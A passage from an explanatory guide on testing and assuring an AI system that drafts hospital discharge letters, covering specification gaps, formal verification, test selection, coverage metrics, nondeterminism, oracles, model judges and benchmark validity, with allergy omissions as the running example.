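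The hospital does not train its model and cannot ask the supplier for versions trained from 50 different seeds, but it can write requirements for situations that distinguish a good version from one that passed its tests by luck. One such requirement is "The letter lists the allergy even if nothing else in the record hints at it." Testers who read it will know to include the case of the broken wrist.

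### What the instructions leave unsaid

The hospital's part of the specification is its instructions to the model, which leave out a great deal. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens to requirements that developers don't state. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), and wrote prompts that each stated a different set of 10.

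In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather when it matters. The hospital's requirement is also conditional, because it applies only if the notes describe a reaction to a drug. A 98% threshold is lenient for the hospital, since a model that omitted one allergy in 50 would reach it.

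Compliance with unstated requirements was also more likely to drop after a model update. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to a newer version of a model, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text.

Stating every requirement also caused problems. Accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as the list grew towards 19 items, with the largest drops in smaller models. Yang and colleagues got better results with a method that tests which requirements a model already meets and leaves those out, which shortened prompts by 43%. Leaving out a safety requirement is risky, though, because the next update may change what the model does by default. The hospital should state the allergy rules in full and leave out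 only style requirements that the model already meets. It should also measure how accurately its own model follows the full list, since these experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025.

A model can answer consistently even when its instructions are ambiguous, so the hospital can't rely on running each record ten times and looking for disagreement to find ambiguities. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with programming tasks made deliberately vague. On one well-known set of tasks, models produced ten programs that behaved identically for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the vague ones, depending on the model and benchmark. In those cases the model had settled on one reading, often not the intended one. If the hospital's model takes "rash after amoxicillin" for a side effect instead of an allergy, all ten drafts may leave it out.

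### Whether a simpler system would do

Not every workable AI system is highly complex, although Synoptix's list of technical gaps claims that even the simplest one is. If that claim were true, the hospital could not simplify the problem before tackling it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for simpler models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. Her main example was a commercial tool that American courts used to assess whether defendants would reoffend. Three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately, and anyone can check them by hand. Rudin also argued that because many models fit the same data, at least one of them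 is likely to be simple.

Her argument does not extend to a nurse's free-text note, which has no columns until a person or program reads it. Language models can, however, be much smaller than the commercial ones. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models with under 10 million parameters on short stories that used only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. The models wrote fluent, mostly consistent stories several paragraphs long. But they lacked nearly all knowledge of the world outside those stories, including every drug name. Even 10 million parameters are also far too many for a person to review one by one.

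OpenAI researchers tried to make a model's weights easier to review by forcing nearly all of them to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). They could then trace how the model did small jobs, such as closing a piece of quoted text in Python with the right kind of quotation mark. But the method needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, which rules it out, at least for now, for a model that has to understand medical notes.

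So Synoptix's claim holds for tasks that need broad knowledge of language, including the hospital's. Synoptix also understates the difficulty, because developers make the system more complex by adding retrieval software, tools and agents around the model.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They concluded that established methods require testers to bound the range of behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole, but not to list every possible behaviour. Agents make the range harder to bound because they choose their own sources, act on what they find and carry memories from one session to the next. For example, an agent that remembers last week's patients differs slightly from the system the hospital tested, even though nobody has changed it.

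Much of this complexity is optional. The hospital needs a language model to understand "came out in hives on amoxicillin", but an ordinary program can copy the allergy field into the letter. The task sets the minimum complexity, and the hospital can lower it by choosing a smaller task. For example, it can send the model one record at a time, without memory, search or tools, and accept that the model will miss allergies in old letters.

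### What a proof about a network covers

For a small enough network, engineers can go beyond testing and use formal verification to prove a statement about every input in some region. The statement consists of a condition on the input and a condition that the output must then satisfy.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each of the system's 45 small networks takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every such encounter, including those that a million simulations would miss.

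The proof is hard because of the network's units, called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If engineers knew which of the two every unit was doing, the network would reduce to linear equations, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids going through them all. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, repairs the mismatches as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. This let Katz and colleagues handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method can keep the amount of work from growing very rapidly with network size in the worst case.

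The best tools now work mainly with bounds. If a unit computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* and *y* each lie between 0 and 1, its result must lie between −1 and 2. A tool can pass ranges like this through every layer to get a guaranteed range for the output. If every value in that range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If not, the range may be too loose, so the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again.

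A yearly competition shows how far this has come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its two developers had built it with Anthropic's Claude Code in about two months. These four sets of problems give an idea of the range:

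| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is sensible across a range of positions and speeds |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of a small picture survives a change of 1/255 in any pixel value |
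| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes, in some cases to a single pixel and in others to all of them |

The impressive-looking result in the last row comes from only 18 problems, and VGG16 has a much simpler design than a language model. Language models are transformers, like the networks in the third row, but have billions of parameters instead of tens of thousands. The designers of those two networks cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, according to the competition's organisers. The networks label only about 60% of pictures correctly in a test with ten categories.

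Even for image classifiers, getting a guarantee means accepting lower accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to be easy to verify, labelled 83.5% of pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify the correct label for 66.0% of pictures against changes of 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The verification tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

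Larger computers and better tools may raise these limits a good deal, but the hospital's more basic problem is that it cannot write the property down. The rule that a small change should not affect the label works for pictures but not for medical notes, where deleting the "no" from "no allergy to penicillin" reverses the meaning. There is also no formula that picks out all the sentences that describe an allergy.

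The sentence filter in the table shows how researchers get around this problem, and the limits of their approach. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reword the sentence in many ways, draw a box around the resulting points, and use the tools to try to prove that a tiny classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

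Engineers can prove that ordinary code has a stated property, such as never crashing with a memory error, though this has traditionally taken experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write some of these proofs, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

Such a proof is about the program, and does not make a language model's behaviour any easier to verify, even if a model wrote the proof. The proof is possible because a memory error has a precise definition that is the same in every program. The hospital can therefore get much stronger evidence about the ordinary software around its model than about the model itself, so it makes sense to move as much of the safety requirement as possible into that software.

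### Narrowing the domain and writing requirements

Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for military systems. They find that current testing practice does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. Narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission or about limits that software enforces while the system runs, remain possible where the methods are mature enough. To make narrower claims of its own, the hospital can narrow the operating domain, replace the broad aim with properties that it can check, and put simple components around the model.

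The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the hospital will use the system. A first version might read:

- the patient is an adult on a general medical ward;
- the notes are typed, in English, and contain no scanned pages;
- the whole record fits within the length that the hospital has tested;
- somebody has completed the allergy field, even if only with "none known".

A program can check each of these conditions from the record and pass any patient who fails one to a doctor, who writes the letter by hand. "The notes are clearly written" would be a poor condition because no simple program can check it. Narrowing the domain means the hospital gives up the tool where it would save the most work, since patients who arrive with a thick file of scanned letters often have the most complicated histories. The claim also no longer covers those patients, and the assurance case has to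 make that clear.

The hospital must next define its terms. It might decide that an allergy is "recorded" if it appears in the allergy field or in the typed notes of the current admission, and that a letter omits the allergy unless the letter names the drug or its family. It must also define the denominator. If one patient in ten has a recorded allergy, one omission in 10,000 letters overall is one in 1,000 letters for patients with a recorded allergy. Finally, the hospital must specify whether the claim covers drafts or the letters that doctors have approved, because doctors will catch some of the mistakes.

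With these settled, the part of "a faithful summary" that concerns allergies breaks down into five requirements:

| Requirement | How the hospital can check it |
|---|---|
| 1. The letter contains every entry in the allergy field, word for word | An ordinary program does the copying, and engineers can test or formally verify it |
| 2. The letter lists every allergic reaction to a drug that the typed notes describe | A person or another model has to judge |
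| 3. The letter says "no known allergies" only if the field says so and the draft lists none | A program compares the field with the draft |
| 4. For every allergy that the model adds, it quotes the sentence in the notes that it relied on | A program searches the notes for that exact sentence |
| 5. No letter leaves the hospital without a doctor's approval | The sending program refuses unapproved letters |

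Under the first requirement, a program, not the model, copies the entries into the letter, which is the easiest part of the job. Engineers could prove that the program copies every entry from any possible list, but the proof would not show whether the nurse filled in the field correctly. The fourth requirement catches many invented allergies, but it cannot catch a missed one, because a model doesn't quote a sentence it has overlooked.

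Nearly all the remaining risk is in the second requirement, and a simple guard can reduce it. A program could search the patient's notes for words such as "rash", "hives" or "anaphylaxis" near a drug name, and hold the letter back if the letter doesn't list that drug. It would stop many harmless letters, including one for a patient whose notes say "no rash with amoxicillin". It would also miss a reaction if a nurse wrote that the patient "swelled up like a balloon". The hospital can add more words to catch more omissions, but this also causes more false alarms, and eventually the doctors who review the held letters start to click through them without reading.

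*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes between constraints, which a system must satisfy all the time, and targets, which it reaches and then puts aside. This distinction helps to divide the work between the model and ordinary software. Writing a readable account of Mrs Smith's stay is a target, and the model can do it. "Never send a letter that lacks an entry from the allergy field" is a constraint that ordinary software can enforce whatever the model writes. Sifakis also argues for building systems from separate parts with distinct functions. In his view, AI components alone cannot currently guarantee the failure rates that safety-critical systems need, which he puts at around one failure per 100 million hours of operation.

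The five requirements still leave out much of what a doctor would mean by "faithful". A letter can satisfy all of them and still list a penicillin allergy that a specialist disproved during the stay, because nobody updated the field. It can give a mild rash and a near-fatal reaction the same prominence. It can also misstate the new dose of warfarin, since none of the five requirements covers doses. The hospital should add a requirement for each of these problems. Doctors on the wards also need a way to report letters that met every requirement but still misled them, so that the hospital can revise the requirements as well as the model's instructions.

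## Choosing tests when conventional software tests do not carry over

The hospital now has to test how well the model finds the allergic reactions described in the typed notes, since most of the remaining risk lies there. Software testers have standard procedures for choosing and running tests. They pick one case from each class of input, add cases at the boundaries between classes, and measure how much of the program the tests exercise. They compare each output with the expected one and rerun the tests after every change. These procedures rely on how people write programs, and most work much less well for a neural network.

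### One case per class, and cases at the boundaries

Suppose a program calculates a dose with one formula for patients under 50 kg and another for everyone else. A tester can try 30 kg and 70 kg and reasonably expect 31 kg and 71 kg to work too, because the program uses the same formula for every weight on the same side of 50 kg. A hospital testing a model that reads patient records might likewise try one record with a penicillin reaction in the nurse's note, one with a reaction to a painkiller and one with no reaction. But the model has no specific code for penicillin reactions. Two notes worded differently can mean the same thing to a doctor but give the model different numerical inputs, and it may get one right and the other wrong.

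*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy. It has 136 families of four questions that need the same skill but differ in details such as names or the order of clauses. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and got the other three right all six times. This was true of 61% to 85% of the families with a mistake, depending on the model. A tester who picked one question at random from such a family would have missed the weak spot three times out of four.

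Results on hospital notes may be less patchy, because the team kept only questions that some model had failed during development, and more than half of them involve pictures. Even so, the hospital should use its classes as a list of what to include and draw many records from each. Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software, helps to spread the records out. The hospital might list five factors:

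- how the note names the drug: generic name, brand name, drug family or a misspelling;
- how it describes the reaction: the word "allergic", the symptoms, or a relative's account;
- where the sentence is: near the beginning, middle or end of the notes;
- how long the notes are: short, medium or long;
- what else they mention: nothing similar, a harmless side effect, or an allergy that a specialist has ruled out.

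These give 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of values, such as a misspelt drug near the end of the notes. The hospital can then write several differently worded records for each of the 16.

Boundary tests catch a common programming mistake. A programmer who means "under 50" may type "50 or under", so testers try 49.9, 50 and 50.1. A neural network also has boundaries where its answer changes, but training puts them in places that nobody chose. *DeepXplore*, an early paper on testing neural networks, reports a self-driving system that correctly turned left on one picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Language models have similar boundaries. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as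 "Htow" did not change the model's answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

The hospital therefore has to search for the boundaries. It can start from a record that the model handles well and change it a little at a time, from "rash after amoxicillin" to "?rash after amoxicillin" to "rash, maybe viral, amoxicillin stopped", until the reaction disappears from the letter. A doctor then decides whether it should have disappeared. Programs can automate some of this. *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation* (Wotawa, 2021) describes tests of emergency braking that used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the best test cases to make new ones.

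Another useful test changes the decisive detail in a familiar story. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or had accepted a false premise. A comparable test record might describe a patient who says she is allergic to penicillin, with a later note explaining that a sulphonamide caused her rash.

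### Structural coverage

Tests can't reveal a mistake in a line of code they never execute, so testers of ordinary programs measure what share of the lines or branches their tests have executed. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because every input goes through the same arithmetic. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input executed 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested.

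They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron, or unit, counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons covered}}{\text{number of neurons in the network}}$$

By this measure, the single random input covered less than 10% of the network. The paper's tool, also called DeepXplore, alters inputs both to activate more neurons and to make several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of wrong behaviours in 15 networks.

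A tiny network shows why full coverage proves little. It takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its output should be the larger one. One unit computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), the other computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), and the network adds the results:

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

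The first two tests pass, and together they switch each unit both on and off, so coverage is complete by any count of single units. But the network computes the difference between the two numbers, which equals the larger one only when the smaller one is zero. The third test exposes this error without activating anything new. Coverage of ordinary code similarly fails to detect code that somebody forgot to write. Engineers can find such omissions by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, which is impossible with a network's weights.

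It was soon doubtful whether coverage had much to do with DeepXplore's success. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that tools of this kind probably found faults because they searched for inputs that fool a network, not because their coverage was high. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, then tested the link directly. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, pushing neuron coverage up by different amounts, and looked at how it correlated with three qualities of a good test set:

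| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the network fail | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| The images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| The network's answers are spread evenly | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage tended to make tests worse. They warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless. They studied only networks that process images, and counted only failures caused by small, deliberate changes to the input.

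Later measures cover groups of neurons and how their outputs vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined a leading measure based on variance and found that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to tell when they have tested enough.

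Ren and colleagues applied seven coverage measures to language models, including BERT and Llama 2. With a low threshold, 5,000 inputs that BERT classified correctly already covered all of its neurons, yet small spelling changes to those inputs could still make it fail. Misspellings that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3% more than misspellings that did not. Most of the measures tracked how varied a set of tests was, and the researchers consider them useful for that but "largely a placebo" for revealing errors.

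The hospital couldn't use these measures anyway, because it can't access a hosted model's neurons. It can get evidence of variety more easily by counting how many of its combinations of drug names, wordings and note lengths appear in the test records.

### Regression tests when outputs vary

When testers rerun a test after a change, they assume any difference in the result comes from the change. With a language model, the difference may instead come from the random choice of words. The obvious remedy is to set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable word.

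Setting a model's temperature to zero does not make its output fully repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes an experiment that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments, up to Feynman's date of birth. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

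The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two words are almost equally probable, the model's choice between them can depend on how busy the server is.

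Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the batch, and then got 1,000 identical answers. In a speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a later version in SGLang, a program for running language models, was about 34% slower than normal on average. Only the supplier of a hosted model can make this change.

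Repeatable output would make faults much easier to investigate, but it would not be enough to make conventional tests work. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that fixed expected outputs, pass-or-fail verdicts and coverage all depend on the same input always giving the same output. But coverage also failed to reveal the fault in the two-unit network above, which always gives the same output for the same input. A repeatable model that misses an allergy in one record will miss it every time it reads that record, but may find the same allergy if the record has one extra space.

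Small changes in prompt formatting have caused large swings in accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces and capital letters, across 53 tasks. Accuracy typically differed by 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst of ten formats, and by 76 points in the most extreme case, with Llama 2.

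Those models are now outdated, and part of the effect came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) reworded prompts in 12 ways. With a rigid scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When another model judged whether the answers had the right meaning, nearly all of this variation disappeared. But when people marked a sample of answers from two of the models, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. Average accuracy can stay steady while the model gets different questions wrong each time. The hospital would still have a problem if a new layout only moved the omissions to other patients.

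Newer models still have some of this sensitivity. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made harmless changes to six multiple-choice tests. The worst of the typing and spacing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Rewording the questions lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points. The researchers ran each version once, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Nurses type in a hurry, so the hospital should leave the spelling mistakes in its test records.

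Kelly and colleagues tested models on families of four questions, each consisting of an original question and changed versions of it, and ran every question four times. A model passed a family only if it answered correctly on all 16 tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they passed only 86% of families on average, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

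GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. It was right on 97.8% of single tries. If every try had carried the same independent risk, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed 92.4%. A hospital that can do only a fixed number of runs may therefore learn more from testing new records than from repeating the same ones many times.

Repeats are still useful for regression tests, where the hospital needs to know whether an update made the letters for a particular record worse. Programmers call a conventional software test that passes nine times out of ten "flaky" and often blame the test, but with a language model the same result may mean that one in ten patients with a record like that gets a letter that omits the allergy. The hospital should record the number of passes for each case instead of a single pass or fail.

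### Deciding whether an output is right

A test also needs an oracle, which decides whether an output is right. The oracle can be a rule, a reference answer, a person or another model. For the dose program, a pharmacist can work out the right number in advance. A discharge letter has thousands of acceptable versions, so comparing it word for word with one reference version would fail nearly every good draft. In its guidelines on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC (2020) calls this the test oracle problem and considers it the main challenge.

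The hospital can avoid part of this problem with a narrower test. Clinicians can list the drug reactions in each test record beforehand, and the test checks only whether the letter includes them. A program that searches for the drug's name will give the right result in many cases, although it would wrongly pass a letter that says "no reaction to penicillin".

Where nobody has made such a list, the hospital could compare the outputs of several models, as DeepXplore does, and have people look at the disagreements. This misses mistakes that the models share, which are quite common, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, with few mistakes on the other three.

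Metamorphic testing needs no reference answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks for that effect. Wotawa gives the example of the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.7, but does know that adding 2π to 1.7 should not change the result. For a chatbot, replacing a word with a synonym should usually leave the substance of the answer unchanged. The hospital could use relations like these:

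| Change to the record | What should happen to the allergies in the letter |
|---|---|
| Replace a brand name with the generic name | They still refer to the same drug |
| Add a note about the patient's parking permit | They stay the same |
| Change the patient's sex, where it has no medical bearing | They stay the same |
| Add "came out in hives on amoxicillin last year" | The letter gains this reaction |
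| Delete the only sentence about a reaction | The letter loses this reaction |

Suppose the letter for Mrs Smith mentions her reaction to amoxicillin, but the mention disappears when a tester adds the note about parking to her record. At least one of the two letters must be wrong, and the tester knows this without reading the rest of the record. The hospital can apply such changes to thousands of real records that no clinician has labelled.

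The method catches only inconsistency, so a model that overlooks the reaction in both versions passes the parking test. The hospital needs some relations that require the letter to change and others that require it to stay the same. It also has to check that each edit to the input does what the tester intended. Moving a note, for instance, might separate "rash after amoxicillin" from the later remark that the rash was measles. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families after an audit found problems such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task.

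### Models as judges

Reading every test letter would take clinicians a long time, so many teams use a second language model as the judge. This works well when the judge only needs to decide whether an answer means the same as a reference answer. Hua and colleagues found that their judge's verdicts closely matched the majority view of human markers. Kelly and colleagues also gave their judge a reference answer. When another model reviewed the answers that the judge had marked wrong, it considered only 3% of them possibly right. That review did not cover the answers that the judge had accepted, which would matter more to the hospital.

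Judges do much worse when they have to notice that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on clinical notes from which the researchers had removed a fact. Among the best set-ups, the most cautious caught 24.6% of these omissions and raised a false alarm on 2.7% of complete notes, while the most sensitive caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Doctors have not necessarily done better. In the one comparable study, where they, like the judges, had no source document, they caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions.

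If the hospital ran the most sensitive judge on 10,000 letters, only one of which had an omission, it would get about 620 false alarms and would probably still miss the omission. The numbers could be very different in practice, because both detection and false alarms rose steeply when the researchers moved from planted omissions to real notes.

*OmitEHR* (2026) compared a specialised method for finding omissions with a pipeline of model judges based on GPT-5-mini. Each flagged ten possible omissions in each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed them without knowing which method had flagged each one. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of the specialised method's findings and 6.8% of the judges'. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% and 33.2%, respectively. The clinicians disagreed on more than a quarter of each method's findings, so a human oracle needs clear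 rules too. They were judging whether any kind of omission mattered clinically, which is a vaguer question than whether a letter names a particular drug.

For test records, the hospital should therefore ask the judge about each item on the clinicians' list, such as "Does this letter include the patient's reaction to amoxicillin?", rather than whether anything is missing. The judge then checks for something present instead of searching for an omission. This method does not work for live patients, because nobody has listed their reactions in advance, so a judge that works well in testing may still miss omissions on the ward.

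Clinicians should also check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including those on letters it passed, so that the hospital can estimate both kinds of error. They should use real omissions where possible. In the study of clinical notes, the same judge scored 0.939 on wrong statements that the researchers had made up but 0.827 on a set that physicians had curated.

### Testing whole scenarios

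Each of these tests covers one record and one letter. But patients are harmed by a chain of events, such as a draft that omits a reaction, a guard that fails to block the draft and a tired doctor who approves it. Scenario tests run the whole system through such a chain. They also have a simpler oracle, because the tester only has to check whether the harm occurs.

Wotawa describes a study of a car's automatic emergency braking that modelled the surroundings (other vehicles, pedestrians and their movements) and systematically combined their properties. Of 319 simulated tests, 9 ended in a crash and another 30 came dangerously close. In one crash, the car ahead braked, a pedestrian crossed from the left, and the system overlooked a second coming from the right. Testing these events separately might never have revealed the fault.

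For the hospital, a scenario might begin with a patient who arrives unconscious with an empty allergy field. Her daughter tells a nurse about an allergic reaction, and the nurse types it into the notes. A doctor opens the draft letter before the nurse has saved the note, the patient moves to another ward, and a different doctor approves the letter the next morning. The test passes if the final letter contains the reaction. Hospital staff can run perhaps a few dozen such scenarios with invented patients, so they should base them on past incidents and near misses. A few dozen passes can't show that failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000, but a single failure can reveal a design fault that testing thousands of letters separately would miss.

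### Conventional tests that remain fully valid

Much of the discharge system is ordinary software, and the standard procedures work as well there as they ever did. Badagi and colleagues recommend testing this deterministic part as a separate layer. For the hospital, the tests could include these:

| Part | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Interface with the records system | Send a record with 400 notes and check that all 400 arrive, in the right order |
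| Access rights | Log in as a clerk from another ward and check that the record does not open |
| Check of the operating domain | Try a patient the day before her 18th birthday and on the day itself |
| Program that copies the allergy field | Try no entries, one entry, fifty entries and a name with an accent |
| Check of the model's quotations | Submit a quotation that differs from the note by one word |
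| Program that sends letters | Try to send a letter that no doctor has approved |
| Handling of faults | Cut the connection to the supplier halfway through a draft |

For the code around the model, one test case per class of inputs is reasonable, the requirements set the boundaries, and coverage shows which lines the tests have not run. To keep the results repeatable, testers can replace the model with a stub, a small program that returns a fixed text. Some of these texts should be as bad as possible, such as an empty draft, a letter that stops mid-sentence or one with the allergy heading twice, because the surrounding code has to cope with whatever the model might write, including things it has never written before.

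Access rights need particular care if the model can use tools. At PocketOS, a conventional test of the agent's access would probably have revealed the danger to the database without involving a model. In the hospital, a tester would log in with the model's account and try to alter a record.

Passing these tests does not show that the parts work together. Wotawa points out that faults often come from untested interactions between components, and argues for testing the parts with AI, the parts without it, and the connections between them. For example, tests using a stub that always writes the heading "Allergies" would not reveal that the real model sometimes writes "Known sensitivities". Once the ordinary code has passed with the stub, the hospital should repeat the interface and guard tests with the real model, running each test several times.

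## Judging whether an evaluation supports the claim

Suppose the hospital tests its pinned system on 500 records, and the system's letters include every reaction the clinicians listed. The hospital still has to decide what this result shows about next month's patients. That is harder to judge from a supplier's benchmark score, because someone else chose the records and how to mark the results.

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, since nobody can observe a personality directly to check the result. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

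### From a score to behaviour on the ward

An argument from a test score usually has two steps. The first goes from the score to an ability (what the model can do) or a tendency (what it usually does). The second goes from that ability or tendency to the model's behaviour in the operating domain, which for the hospital is typed notes about adults on general medical wards.

Either step can fail on its own. If the model saw the test records during training, its score is weak evidence that it can find reactions in new ones. Even if it can find reactions in two pages of tidy notes, it may miss them in forty pages of untidy notes by several people. A low score can also mislead, because a model might find every reaction but list them under "Known sensitivities", which the marking program doesn't check.

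The hospital can shorten this argument by running a random sample of its own recent records through its own software. It then needs no theory of what "medical summarisation ability" is, only evidence that the summaries are marked correctly, that the model behaves the same way in the test as on the ward, and that future patients will resemble recent ones.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 specialists then checked the remaining papers and reviewed the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

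| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| The benchmark includes complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The designers used only data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| They used such data for part of the benchmark | A further 27.0% |
| The paper gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
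| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

These percentages are approximate. Two people who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which may be the kind a hospital supplier quotes.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

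1. Define the property, and say what the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure only that property, and test separately for other skills the task needs, such as producing a particular output format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for items to leak into training data, for example by keeping some of them secret.
6. Use statistics when comparing models.
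7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the property of interest or from something else.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

Reused exam questions show why the choice of items matters. Exams taken without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers. A hospital that tests a model on cases from a medical textbook has a similar problem, since those cases leave out details that would distract from the lesson.

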